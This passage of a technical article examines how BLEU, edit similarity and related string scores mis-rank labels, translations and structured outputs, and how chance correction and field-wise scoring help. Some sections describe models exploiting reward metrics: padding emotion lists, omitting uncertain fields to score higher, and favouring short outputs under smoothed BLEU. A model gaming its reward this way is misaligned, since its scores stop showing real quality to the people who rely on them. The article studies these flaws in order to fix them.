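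The wrong answer "refund" scores 0 with these settings, so it ranks below the correct sentence. A scorer that adds 1 to the n-gram counts at all four orders reverses the ranking, giving "refund" 0.84 and the correct sentence 0.36.

### Why add-one smoothing favours short output

The same kind of smoothing caused a problem in machine translation, where developers used sentence BLEU to tune their systems. *Optimizing for Sentence-Level BLEU+1 Yields Short Translations* (Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel, 2012) investigated why one popular tuning method produced translations that were too short.

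Translation systems at the time ranked candidate translations by a weighted sum of several component scores, and a tuning program searched for the weights that gave the best BLEU. Pairwise ranking optimisation (PRO) does this tuning sentence by sentence. It scores each candidate with BLEU+1, which adds 1 to the match and total counts at every n-gram order. For each sentence, it samples 5,000 pairs of candidates, drops those whose scores differ by 0.05 or less, and keeps the 50 pairs with the largest differences. It then trains a classifier to prefer the higher-scoring translation in each pair.

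Adding 1 to both counts amounts to assuming an extra matching n-gram of each length, and so an extra word in the reference. The brevity penalty still uses the reference's original length. Smoothing therefore raises the precision part without changing the penalty, so short outputs lose relatively less of their score than in ordinary BLEU.

With this smoothing, shortening a completely wrong answer can raise its score, and the effect is clear with short labels. Against a four-word label, a completely wrong four-word answer scores 0.30. Removing one of its words raises the precision part to 0.45, and the brevity penalty of 0.72 brings the score down to 0.32.

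#### The fixes

Nakov and colleagues tried several repairs:

- Drop the smoothing.
- "Ground" the precision part by subtracting the value it would have with no matches, so that a completely wrong translation scores 0.
- Add 1 to the reference length in the penalty as well, to match the extra n-grams.
- "Unclip" the penalty, so that it rises above 1 for translations longer than the reference and becomes a bonus.
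- Replace sentence BLEU with corpus BLEU, by adding each candidate's counts to running totals from other sentences.

They tested these on Arabic-to-English translation, using NIST data, which has four references per sentence, and IWSLT data, which comes from a contest in translating talks and has one. They also ran the IWSLT experiment with the tuning and test sets swapped. Each cell below gives the length ratio on the tuning data (output length divided by reference length), then BLEU on the test data, averaged over three runs.

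| Tuning objective | NIST | IWSLT | IWSLT, swapped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLEU+1 | 0.981 / 48.45 | 0.958 / 26.34 | 0.952 / 26.45 |
| No smoothing | 0.987 / 48.58 | 0.970 / 26.46 | 0.953 / 26.49 |
| Grounded | 0.986 / 48.62 | 0.975 / 26.48 | 0.967 / 26.75 |
| Reference length + 1 | 0.988 / 48.65 | 0.987 / 26.38 | 0.991 / 27.10 |
| Reference length + 1, grounded | 0.992 / 48.79 | 0.996 / 26.33 | 1.003 / 27.07 |
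| Unclipped penalty | 0.992 / 48.81 | 1.024 / 25.63 | 1.033 / 26.40 |
| Corpus BLEU | 1.000 / 48.59 | 1.000 / 26.20 | 1.000 / 26.74 |

The largest gain came on the swapped data, where adding 1 to the reference length raised the length ratio from 0.952 to 0.991 and test BLEU by 0.65 points. On the test data the ratio rose from 0.945 to 0.982. The smaller brevity penalty would by itself have added about 1.1 points, so the precision part must have fallen slightly. Nakov and colleagues measured quality only with BLEU, so the experiment doesn't show whether readers would have preferred the longer translations.

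Smoothing only partly explains the short translations. Removing it barely changed the length ratio on the swapped data, from 0.952 to 0.953. Changing how PRO selects its pairs also made little difference there, and raised the ratio on the unswapped IWSLT data only to 0.967. Using corpus BLEU brought the ratio to 1.000 on all three tuning sets. Corpus BLEU pools the lengths, so a long translation can make up for a short one, whereas sentence-level scoring gives no reason to make a translation longer than its reference.

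To test whether the score, rather than PRO, was the cause, the researchers used BLEU+1 in MIRA, another tuning algorithm, which normally uses a form of corpus BLEU. MIRA's ratio on the swapped data fell from 0.998 to 0.974. PRO's ratio was even lower, so PRO probably adds some bias too.

A perfect length ratio did not guarantee the best test score. On the unswapped IWSLT data, corpus BLEU lost 0.14 points because the tuning and test sets had different ratios of reference length to source length. The researchers recommend trying several fixes and keeping the one whose ratio on the tuning data is closest to 1.

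In *Analyzing Optimization for Statistical Machine Translation*, Guzmán, Nakov and Vogel (2015) tuned systems separately on short, medium and long sentences, all far longer than labels. Systems tuned with PRO produced output slightly shorter than the reference on short sentences and increasingly longer than the reference on long ones. They attribute this to add-one smoothing, which changes small counts more than large ones.

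The fixes suit ranking candidate translations, but most are unsuitable for grading labels. With 1 added to the reference length, a perfect answer to the one-word label "billing" has a BP of e^(1 − 2/1) and scores 0.37, while "billing ticket" has no penalty and scores 0.76. With grounding, the perfect answer scores 0.16.

### Sentence BLEU as a training reward

Developers now use text-similarity scores as the *reward* when training language models by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same input, a program scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. A common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

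This division magnifies small biases in the score. Suppose a model writes eight completely wrong answers to a ticket, four with four words and four with three. BLEU+1 gives the four-word answers 0.30 and the three-word answers 0.32. After the division, the short answers have a value of +1 and the long ones −1, the same as if half the group had been right and half wrong. With unsmoothed BLEU, all eight answers score 0, and the model learns nothing from the group.

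Because of the penalty, a model can also learn to leave out values it is unlikely to get right. With sacreBLEU's default smoothing and effective order on, an output that omits the priority always scores 0.72. A guess scores 1 if it is right and 0.59 if it is wrong, so guessing gives a higher expected score only if the model is right more than 30 percent of the time. With method 1, a wrong priority scores 0.40, and this threshold rises to 53 percent. The choice of smoothing method therefore affects how often the trained model leaves the field blank.

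#### Long answers and translations

The best evidence for BLEU as a reward comes from much longer text. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) trained three small models to follow general instructions, using BLEU against a reference answer as the reward, and compared this with training on a *reward model*, a neural network that learns to predict which answers people prefer. On four benchmarks graded by a language model, the average score of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 34.3 to 44.6 with BLEU and to 45.9 with the reward model. Random rewards gave 35.3, so the gain came from BLEU rather than from the training procedure alone.

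Ordinary fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate the reference answers, did about as well or better with the same number of training steps. It scored 45.8 on Qwen2.5-7B, 37.7 against 33.8 for BLEU on Qwen2.5-3B, and 32.1 against 32.2 on Llama-3.1-8B. In these tests, BLEU was a workable reward but did not clearly improve on fine-tuning.

Two of the researchers also compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote them. The first judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good as the reward model's in 67.5 percent of pairs, and the second did so in 52.5 percent. The second annotator therefore preferred the reward model's answer in the other 47.5 percent.

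The BLEU-trained models still wrote long answers. Qwen2.5-7B's output averaged 686 tokens with BLEU training, compared with 554 with the reward model and 947 after a single pass of ordinary fine-tuning. When references are hundreds of tokens long, adding 1 to a count has almost no effect.

The length of the chosen reference still mattered. Chang and colleagues found that BLEU agreed less with human preferences when the reference and the answers differed more in length (correlation −0.78). Training on references written by Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an average score of 34.6, against 42.4 with Claude's and 45.3 with the original dataset's. Gemini's references averaged 670 tokens, but the training setup capped the model's answers at 512, so many answers could not reach the reference length. This may explain part of the poor result.

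In translation, a BLEU reward reliably raises BLEU, but other measures don't always improve. In *MT-R1-Zero*, Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to translate between Chinese and English with three rewards: BLEU, COMETKiwi (a neural network trained on human ratings of translations), and the sum of the two. They also scored the output with XCOMET, another neural metric that was not part of any reward.

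| Reward | Chinese to English: BLEU | COMETKiwi | XCOMET | English to Chinese: BLEU | COMETKiwi | XCOMET |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | 18.23 | 68.27 | 84.99 | 31.14 | 63.38 | 69.83 |
| BLEU | 23.56 | 65.35 | 82.12 | 40.11 | 64.57 | 70.21 |
| COMETKiwi | 16.62 | 71.66 | 86.07 | 23.07 | 72.07 | 79.37 |
| Sum of both | 23.98 | 70.81 | 86.17 | 40.97 | 69.43 | 76.36 |

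The BLEU reward raised BLEU by 5 points for translation into English but lowered both neural scores. It raised all three scores for translation into Chinese, though the neural scores rose by only about 1 point or less. The summed reward did better than the BLEU reward alone on every measure, including BLEU.

*Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) reports less favourable results for BLEU. The study translated between Tibetan and Chinese and judged the output by the similarity of sentence vectors. A reward that combined vector similarity with a check for the right language scored best, and adding BLEU to it lowered the score to 0.6175. The test favours the winning reward because vector similarity was both part of that reward and the measure of quality.

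*Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (2025) also found that the best reward depended on the measure when training a model to answer spoken questions. The rewards were BLEU, several versions of ROUGE, and the related score METEOR. Training on each one gave the best score on that metric, usually with lower scores on the others. Training on BLEU gave the highest average, but that average included only text-similarity scores.

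#### Rewards that favour long output

Other rewards encourage longer outputs. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) trained a model to name the emotions in a video, with a reward based on how well its emotion words matched the reference labels. The metric ignored synonyms, so extra words barely lowered the score and each gave another chance of a match. The model listed more and more emotions until the researchers multiplied the reward by a penalty for long lists.

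*Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities* (2026) also needed a length penalty for its reward, SARI, which scores simplified text by comparing it with both the original and a reference. The penalty left the reward unchanged for outputs up to five words longer than the reference and cut it steeply beyond that.

Replacing BLEU's precision component with a recall-based score removes its protection against padding. *RVLF* (2025), a sign language translation system, uses a weighted sum of BLEU and ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts.

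#### Structured output

BLEU has also been used as a reward for structured output. *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation* (2026) trains a model to translate drone instructions into logical formulas, with BLEU as one of several reward terms. The researchers note that a small token error can invalidate a whole formula, and they use BLEU to give the model a signal before it gets formulas exactly right. But BLEU can remain high despite a serious error. A 20-token formula with one wrong token in the middle scores 0.86, whether the error is harmless or sends the drone to the wrong place.

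Google researchers designed a BLEU variant called GLEU for reinforcement learning on single sentences, and NLTK includes it. It counts all matching n-grams of one to four tokens together and divides by the number of n-grams in the prediction or in the reference, whichever is larger. Missing and extra words therefore both lower the score, with no separate penalty or smoothing. The billing label has ten n-grams. "category billing priority" matches six of them and scores 0.6, and so does "category billing priority low". Guessing the priority instead of omitting it therefore doesn't lower the score, and a correct guess raises it by 0.4. The correct nine-word sentence scores 4/30, or 0.13.

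## Structured labels: shared template text, chance level and scoring by field

Every label for the support tickets contains the words "category" and "priority", so a model that follows the format gets credit for those words whatever values it writes. The table shows scores for six answers to the ticket whose reference label is "category billing priority high". The BLEU column gives sacreBLEU's sentence score, divided by 100, with method 3 smoothing and effective order turned on. The last column gives the share of fields that a person would mark as right, assuming the company's staff say "urgent" when they mean high priority.

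| Case | Prediction | Edit similarity | Single-word precision | Sentence BLEU | Exact match | Fields right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact match | category billing priority high | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One wrong field | category billing priority low | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both fields wrong | category refund priority low | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct paraphrase | urgent billing issue | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0 | 1 |
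| Correct, extra words | the category is billing and the priority is high | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.07 | 0 | 1 |
| Missing field | category billing | 0.53 | 1 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.5 |

An answer with both fields wrong still gets an edit similarity of 0.67 and a precision of 0.50, higher than the paraphrase and the full sentence, which get every field right. These scores come mostly from the template text, which is the same in every label. "Category", "priority" and the spaces next to them make up 19 of the label's 30 characters, and "refund" adds one more match because it shares an "n" with "billing". Two of the four words also match, which gives the precision of 0.50. The answer's BLEU is only 0.19 because no two neighbouring words match, but the full sentence's BLEU is even lower.

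A longer template raises all three scores. If the company put "support ticket" in front of every label, the answer with both fields wrong would score 0.78 on edit similarity, 0.67 on precision and 0.32 on BLEU.

### The limit argument and the Excision Score

The same problem arises when a program grades a model's edits to an existing document. *Excision Score* (Gruzinov, Sycheva and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text made up of a long passage X and a short passage Y. A user asks a model to replace Y with Z, but the model replaces it with an unrelated passage W, so the program compares XW with the reference XZ. If X has 90 words and each ending has 10, BLEU and word-level edit similarity are both about 0.90. If X has 990 words, both are about 0.99. Both scores approach 1 as X grows, although the model failed to make the requested edit.

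The researchers set out five criteria for a score that compares two revisions of the same original:

- It rises when the prediction and the reference make the same edit.
- It falls when they make different edits.
- It ignores text that the original, the prediction and the reference all share.
- It rises as the original moves further away from a fixed prediction and reference, because the two then agree on more changes.
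- It gives credit for edits that differ in form but have the same effect, such as the same function placed elsewhere in a program.

By the third criterion, adding "support ticket" to every label shouldn't change any score, because it gives no information about any individual ticket.

The Excision Score finds the longest sequence of tokens that the original, the prediction and the reference share in the same order, deletes it from each text, and scores the rest with SARI. SARI averages how well the prediction matches the reference on added, kept and deleted n-grams. Without the deletion, a model that returns the original unchanged can get up to a third of the maximum SARI score, because its score for kept n-grams is close to 1. With the deletion, it scores 0. For the ticket, the original could be the blank form "category priority". Deleting those words leaves "billing high" and "refund low",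 which have no words in common.

Gruzinov and colleagues tested the score on HumanEvalFix, a set of 984 faulty pieces of code in six programming languages. Nine language models each tried to repair every piece three times, which gave 26,568 answers, and 45 percent of them passed the tests that came with the code. The researchers measured how strongly each score correlated with passing, then repeated the calculation after adding 2,000 to 3,000 random characters to the front of the original code, the reference and the answer.

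| Score | Correlation with passing | After adding shared text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Excision Score, by token | 0.643 | unchanged |
| Excision Score, by line | 0.599 | unchanged |
| SARI | 0.572 | 0.549 |
| BLEU | 0.505 to 0.520 | 0.439 to 0.451 |
| Edit similarity | 0.505 to 0.520 | 0.391 to 0.403 |

(The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals.)

There was no significant advantage on CanItEdit, a smaller set of Python programs in which the reference changes about 21 percent of the code, compared with 5 percent in HumanEvalFix. So the correction matters most when nearly all of the text is shared. The two values make up 37 percent of the characters in the ticket label, but a much smaller share of a JSON record with long field names.

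#### Copying as a baseline

Scoring a system that copies its input unchanged is a simple way to measure how much credit shared text earns. In *FRUIT*, Logan, Passos and colleagues (2021) asked models to update the introductions of Wikipedia articles with new information, and tested them on 914 hand-checked updates. Copying the old article unchanged scored 77.4 on ROUGE according to the paper's text, the figure that Gruzinov and colleagues cite, but the paper's table gives 78.1, 69.3 and 75.0 for three versions of ROUGE. EDIT5, the model they built for the task, scored 78.6, 69.1 and 72.7, so copying beat it on two of the three.

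Logan and colleagues then compared only the sentences that had changed. Copying fell to 0, and EDIT5 got 46.3, 32.4 and 39.6.

Medical reports have a similar weakness because many of them repeat the same phrases. In *Inspecting state of the art performance and NLP metrics*, Pino, Parra and colleagues (2020) compared leading systems that write reports from medical images with deliberately naive ones, and the naive systems came close on most of the usual scores. In *Producing radiologist-quality reports for interpretable artificial intelligence* (2018), the same model design got an average BLEU of 25.67 when trained to reproduce sentences from the original reports and 77.97 when trained on simplified sentences with a small vocabulary. Simple sentences are easier to reproduce, so the higher score isn't evidence of better image reading. The researchers also left out images without fractures,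 which all had the same sentence, because the model would have reproduced it perfectly and inflated the score.

### The chance level

The *chance level* of a score is the average that wrong or unrelated labels receive. When the set of allowed labels is small, a program can compute it by scoring every wrong label against every reference. Suppose the company allows three categories (billing, refund and shipping) and two priorities (high and low), which makes six labels. Scoring each label against the other five gives an average edit similarity of 0.77, a precision of 0.65 and a BLEU score of 0.34. A model with an average edit similarity of 0.80 may therefore be little better than one that always picks a wrong label.

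Only exact match has a chance level of 0 here. Even the share of correct fields has a chance level of 0.30, because three of the five wrong labels get one field right.

When there are too many possible labels to list, a program can estimate the chance level by shuffling the predictions so that each is paired with another item's reference, scoring them, and averaging over many shuffles. Shuffling preserves how often the model used each label, which a plain list of wrong labels ignores. The result approaches the average over all pairs of a prediction and another item's reference, so for a few hundred items a program can score every pair instead of shuffling. Statisticians make a similar correction when they compare ways of sorting items into groups. *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures* (2015) works out the expected similarity of two random groupings with the size of every group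 fixed.

#### Which wrong answers to use

The chance level should be estimated by pairing the tested model's own answers with the wrong references. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) used word-vector similarity to score how well models recover the names of variables and functions from compiled programs. The researchers first estimated chance by pairing the correct names of different items, which gave 0.306. But models write different kinds of names from human programmers. The researchers then paired each model's own names with the wrong items, 1,000 times over, and got a substantially lower chance level. One method that had looked no better than chance now looked clearly better.

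The same happens with tickets. Against the billing label, the sentence "the category is refund and the priority is low" has a precision of 2/9, or 0.22, while "category refund priority low" has a precision of 0.50, although both contain the same two errors. A chance level computed from well-formed labels would be far too high for a model that answers in sentences.

*Multilingual Brain Decoding Reveals Shared Cortical Semantic Geometry* (2026), which reconstructs text from brain activity, uses a similarly careful random baseline. The baseline runs the same search procedure as the real system, with the same text length and candidate words, but replaces the score that guides the search with a random number. The researchers generated 200 random texts for each test text.

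#### Rescaling

With a chance level b, a program can stretch the scale so that chance becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1:

rescaled score = (score − b) / (1 − b)

*BERTScore* (2019), which compares words by their vectors in a neural network, uses this formula. Its developers computed b from a million pairs of random sentences for each language and network. They rescaled the scores only to make them easier to read, and note that the ranking of systems stays the same.

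For the ticket answers, b is 0.77 for edit similarity. Rescaling lowers the score of the answer with one wrong field from 0.87 to 0.42, and the score of the answer with both wrong from 0.67 to −0.45. These scores describe both answers more fairly. But the correct full sentence drops to −0.63 and still ranks below them, because rescaling doesn't change the order. Gruzinov and colleagues raise the same objection to rescaling their code scores, since a linear change leaves every correlation with the test results unchanged.

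The template has little effect on a ranking if every answer follows the format. Unless a model swaps the two values, single-word precision is then 0.5 plus half the share of correct fields, so it ranks models exactly as field accuracy does. The template does distort comparisons between answers in different formats, or between labels with different templates.

*Multilingual Brain Decoding* divides by the standard deviation of the random scores instead of by 1 − b. The result is how many standard deviations a system scores above chance. This puts several scores on one scale, but it does not show how close the system is to a perfect answer.

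Another correction works on each answer separately. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, describe scores that compare an answer with its own reference and with the reference for an unrelated task, and give credit only for matching its own reference better. Wording common to all references then earns nothing. They also propose checking any score by replacing an answer with one written for a different task and seeing whether the score falls.

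A rough version for the tickets subtracts the average precision against all six labels from the precision against the correct label. The exact match gets 1 − 0.71 = 0.29, the full sentence 0.13, the paraphrase 0.22, and the answer with both fields wrong −0.21. The full sentence and the paraphrase, both correct, now rank above the wrong answer, which rescaling could not achieve. But "category billing" gets 0.33, more than the exact match, because precision still doesn't measure what an answer leaves out.

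#### A constant answer can win

Suppose 90 of 100 tickets have the label "category billing priority low" and the other 10 have "category billing priority high". Model A outputs the low-priority label for every ticket, regardless of content. Model B labels all 10 high-priority tickets correctly but also labels 20 of the low-priority tickets as high.

| Score | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
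| Edit similarity | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Single-word precision | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Sentence BLEU | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Exact match | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Fields right | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Balanced accuracy on priority | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Any of the first five, rescaled by the model's own chance level | 0 | 0.41 |

Model A does better than Model B on the first five scores, although it would leave every urgent ticket waiting. Scoring by field doesn't help, because Model A's advantage comes from the most common label, not the template text. Balanced accuracy does help, because it computes the share of correct answers separately for each true value and averages the shares. Model A gets every low ticket right and no high one, so its average is 0.5. Model B gets 70 of 90 low tickets and all 10 high ones right, so its average is about 0.89. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*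 (2025), a study of medical reports, uses balanced accuracy for fields with a fixed set of categories.

Shuffling also shows that Model A does no better than chance. Its predictions are all the same, so its score doesn't change when they are shuffled. Model B matches the reference on 80 percent of tickets and would match on 66 percent after a shuffle. Its gain over chance is 0.14 out of a possible 0.34, or 0.41. The first five scores in the table all give 0.41 because the tickets have only two labels. For exact match, this calculation is Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between two people who label the same items.

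#### Short and long labels in one average

When a test set mixes label formats, wrong answers can score very differently depending on the format. Suppose half the reference labels are single words such as "billing" and half use the four-word format. Predicting "refund" for "billing" gets an edit similarity of 0.14, while a four-word label with both fields wrong gets 0.67. A model that gets every short label right and both fields wrong in every long one averages 0.83, while a model with the opposite pattern averages 0.57, even though both are right on half the items. Reporting the formats separately avoids this problem, as does rescaling each format's scores by its own chance level before averaging.

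### Five repairs on the same answers

The next table shows the results of applying several repairs to the six answers. The strict parser reads the word after "category" and the word after "priority" as the two values. The value search looks for allowed values anywhere in the answer and marks a field wrong if it finds none or more than one for that field. The nearest-label method replaces the answer with the one of the six allowed labels that has the highest edit similarity to it, then compares fields. The last column gives the F1 score of the values that the value search finds.

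| Prediction | Fields right (person) | Edit similarity, template removed | Strict parser | Value search | Nearest label | F1 of values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| category billing priority high | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| category billing priority low | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| category refund priority low | 0 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| urgent billing issue | 1 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
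| the category is billing and the priority is high | 1 | 0.40 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| category billing | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

#### Removing the template

Deleting "category" and "priority" from both texts stops the shared words from inflating scores, so the answer with both fields wrong correctly scores lowest. Extra words and synonyms still lower the score, so the two correct answers in other wordings score below the one with a wrong priority. The deletion also leaves a two-word label, so BLEU again needs special rules for the missing 3-grams and 4-grams.

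*CrystalBLEU*, a version of BLEU for code, discounts shared text automatically by ignoring the most frequent n-grams, many of which appear in unrelated programs because of the language's syntax. It separated similar from dissimilar code 1.9 to 4.5 times as well as ordinary BLEU and an earlier variant for code. *David vs. Goliath* (2025), a study of models that write driving scenarios, ignores the 500 most frequent n-grams, which is within the range of 100 to 1,000 that *CrystalBLEU* recommends for Java and C++.

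The six ticket labels contain only 30 different n-grams, so even the lowest of those recommended settings would delete all of them and leave nothing to score. Dropping two n-grams would remove exactly "category" and "priority". With a small label set, a person can list the template words by hand, but should check that none of them also appears in a value. For example, deleting "priority" would damage a category called "priority shipping".

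#### Comparing field by field

A parser turns the answer into named values, and the grader compares each value with the reference value of the same name. The strict parser gives the same result as the person on the four answers that use the label's wording. It fails on the full sentence because the word after "category" is "is". The value search fixes that but can't recognise "urgent" without a list of synonyms. It would also accept "not billing" as billing.

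Once the values are separate, each field can have its own scoring rule. In *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026), the schema that lists the fields also sets each one's scoring rule. Identifiers must match exactly, status values may differ in capitalization, amounts of money may differ by up to 0.1 percent, and a language model decides whether two pieces of free text mean the same thing. *SO-Bench* (2025), which tests structured answers about images, uses exact matching by default and also has a model mark every field as exact, fuzzy or ignored.

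The right tolerance depends on the field. *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?* (2026) accepts numbers within 2 percent of the correct one. That tolerance is reasonable for the paper's subject, field experiments on crops, but it would also accept account number 10200 for 10100.

Partial credit for spelling can give opposites a high score, as described earlier. For text fields, the same study uses character-level ROUGE-L, which is the same as the insertion-and-deletion version of edit similarity. Ferguson and colleagues accept a fuzzy match at an edit similarity of 0.8, which would accept "hypotension" for "hypertension". Applied to a whole ticket label, that threshold would also accept the answer with the wrong priority, which scores 0.87. Applied to the priority field alone, it would reject "low", which scores 0.

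*VAREX* (2026), a benchmark for extracting data from documents, uses exact match between the normalised predicted and reference values as its main score. It reports ANLS, an edit similarity with a cut-off, only to distinguish complete misses from small formatting differences.

*The Structured Output Benchmark* scored 21 models both by exact values and by F1 on the words in each value, and its results suggest how much the choice between these metrics matters. On 5,000 text records, GPT-5 ranked fourth on word overlap (0.878) but thirteenth on exact values (0.795). On meeting transcripts, the best model scored 0.464 on word overlap and only 0.237 on exact values.

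Only some of the extra credit is deserved. Exact match gives nothing for correct answers such as "United States" when the reference is "American", or "USA" when the reference is "United States". But in one transcript the target age range was "15 to 35 years" and a model returned "25 to 35". Two of the answer's three words match, so it gets an F1 of 0.57 even though it leaves out customers under 25.

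A grader must also choose whether to average accuracy over fields or count a record as correct only when every field is right. If a model gets each field right 90 percent of the time, independently, it gets both ticket fields right 81 percent of the time. With 11 fields, the median for documents in *VAREX*, it would get only 31 percent of records fully right. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, GPT-5.4 got 82.5 percent of values right on text but only 48.6 percent of whole answers. The field average is more useful when a person will check the fields, and whole-record accuracy is more useful when a system will act on records without checking them.

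#### Answers that the parser can't read

Field scoring needs a rule for answers that break the format, and the rule can change which model looks best. In *Claim Automation using Large Language Model*, Mo, Quan and colleagues (2026) had models write the repair for a car warranty claim in a fixed format. They checked 200 claims by hand and computed accuracy only on usable answers, those from which a person could extract an action. The last column adds the accuracy over all claims, which is the share of usable answers multiplied by the accuracy on those answers.

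| Model | Followed format (%) | Usable (%) | Right, of usable (%) | Right, of all (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1, 8 billion parameters | 0 | 8 | 56.0 | 4.5 |
| The same, with format instructions | 6.5 | 29.5 | 64.4 | 19.0 |
| Qwen, with format instructions | 86.5 | 97.5 | 62.1 | 60.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, fine-tuned on past claims | 100 | 100 | 81.5 | 81.5 |

DeepSeek-R1 with instructions looks slightly better than Qwen on usable answers, but it gets less than a third as many right over all claims. Mo and colleagues note that their method favours the models that were not fine-tuned.

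Ferguson and colleagues found the same distortion when six models extracted data from 35 documents. GPT-5 produced valid output for only 13 documents, the second-fewest of the six models, but had the highest accuracy on valid output, 80.4 percent. Its valid outputs were mainly for the easiest type of document. Ferguson and colleagues say that accuracy on valid output is based on a biased sample, and they count every field in an unreadable answer as wrong. *The Structured Output Benchmark* likewise sets all its content scores to 0 when an answer doesn't match the schema.

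*AgenticIE* has a milder version of the problem because it compares values only for field names that the model returned correctly. A model can raise its value score by omitting the hard fields, so that score means little without the share of field names found, which the paper also reports.

The share of correct fields doesn't distinguish omitted values from invented ones. Ferguson and colleagues separate fields that have a value, fields that the model explicitly left empty, and fields that are absent from the output. If the reference has a value and the output lacks the field, the model omitted something. If the reference is empty and the model supplies a value, the model invented it. For the ticket, "category billing" and "category billing priority low" both have one correct field, but only the first omits the priority.

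#### Mapping to the nearest allowed label

Because the company allows only six labels, a grader can replace any answer with the most similar one. The full sentence then counts as correct, because its most similar label is the right one, at 0.63. This also corrects typing errors such as "hihg".

The method goes wrong on the other two incomplete or reworded answers. "Urgent billing issue" has an edit similarity of 0.37 to "category billing priority high" and 0.38 to "category billing priority low". The low label scores higher only because "low" is a letter shorter than "high", so the method gives an urgent ticket low priority. For the same reason, "category billing" maps to the low label, at 0.55 against 0.53 for the high label, which adds a priority that the model never wrote. Both answers score 0.5 in the table, the same as if the model had written "low".

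A minimum similarity of 0.6 would reject both answers and keep the full sentence, but that threshold fits these six examples and might not fit others. It is safer to map each field separately, and to leave a field empty when no allowed value is close or when two are equally close. Similar values still cause trouble. For example, the misspelling "hypetension" is one edit away from both "hypertension" and "hypotension".

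A team that uses nearest-label mapping in its test also needs to use it in the product. Otherwise the test measures the model together with a repair step that customers don't get.

#### Lists as sets

Some fields hold several values in no particular order, such as the topics of an email, but a string score depends on the order in which the model lists them. *The Structured Output Benchmark* also compares lists by position, so the right values in the wrong order score 0. It does this because order matters in data such as the lines of a receipt, and the paper acknowledges that the rule is too harsh for lists whose order means nothing.

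For unordered lists, a program can compare sets. If the reference topics are billing, refund and login, and the model returns refund, billing and shipping, then two of the three predicted values are right (precision 0.67) and two of the three reference values are found (recall 0.67). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, also 0.67. *A Domain-Adapted Pipeline for Structured Information Extraction from Police Incident Announcements* (2025) uses Jaccard similarity for its category codes. Jaccard similarity is the number of shared values divided by the number of distinct values across both sets, which here is 2/4, or 0.5. F1 and Jaccard always rank two answers to the same item the same way, because Jaccard equals F1 / (2 − F1).

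F1 penalizes listing every topic. If an email has one topic and the model returns all six that the company allows, recall is 1 but precision is 1/6, so F1 is 0.29. The program also needs a rule that scores two empty lists as 1.

The last column of the repair table treats the ticket's two values as a set. The answer "Category billing" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67, compared with 0.5 for the answer with a wrong priority. Here F1 is higher when a field is left blank than when it is wrong, while the share of correct fields is the same in both cases.

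Scoring a list of records, such as the athletes in a table of sports results, requires first matching predicted records to reference records. Ferguson and colleagues use a language model for this step, which returns the matched pairs, the missed records and the spurious ones. The program then computes F1 from the number of each and scores the fields of each matched pair.

#### Restricting the output

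Many services can now force a model's answer to fit a schema through constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the format at each step. If the ticket schema requires both fields and lists their allowed values, the model can't write the paraphrase, the full sentence or the answer with a missing field, but it can still write the answers with wrong values. Exact match then works without a parser, and the template text adds the same credit to every answer.

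The published gains in accuracy from enforcing a schema are small. *The Structured Output Benchmark* compared three models with and without enforcement on 115 meeting transcripts. The share of answers that fitted the schema rose by about 10 percentage points for two Gemini models but fell from 86.9 to 80.8 percent for GPT-5.4. The share of correct values changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 points.

Enforcement made results worse on larger schemas. Ferguson and colleagues reran all 210 of their extractions with the providers' structured-output modes, and the share of valid answers fell from 51 to 37 percent. Every provider rejected the résumé schema, which had produced valid answers in 26 of 42 attempts when it was only part of the instructions. GPT-5's accuracy on credit agreements, which it had handled well, fell from 86.9 to 70.0 percent. The researchers suggest that tracking a complicated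 grammar may compete with reading the document, but they didn't test this.

Their schemas had up to 369 fields, and some had several levels of nesting, so these failures are unlikely on a ticket label with two fields and five allowed values. Requiring a value can cause a different problem on a small schema. If an email gives no hint of its urgency, a model that must choose between "high" and "low" has to guess, and the guess looks like any other answer. Adding "unknown" to the allowed values lets the model avoid guessing and lets the grader count omissions separately from wrong priorities.

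## How well the scores agree with human judgement, and what can replace them

People trust string scores in large part because a 2002 test found that BLEU, averaged over hundreds of sentences, ranks translation systems almost exactly as human readers do. Grading labels requires agreement on single answers, where later studies have mostly found that string scores match human judgement much less well.

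### The case for BLEU

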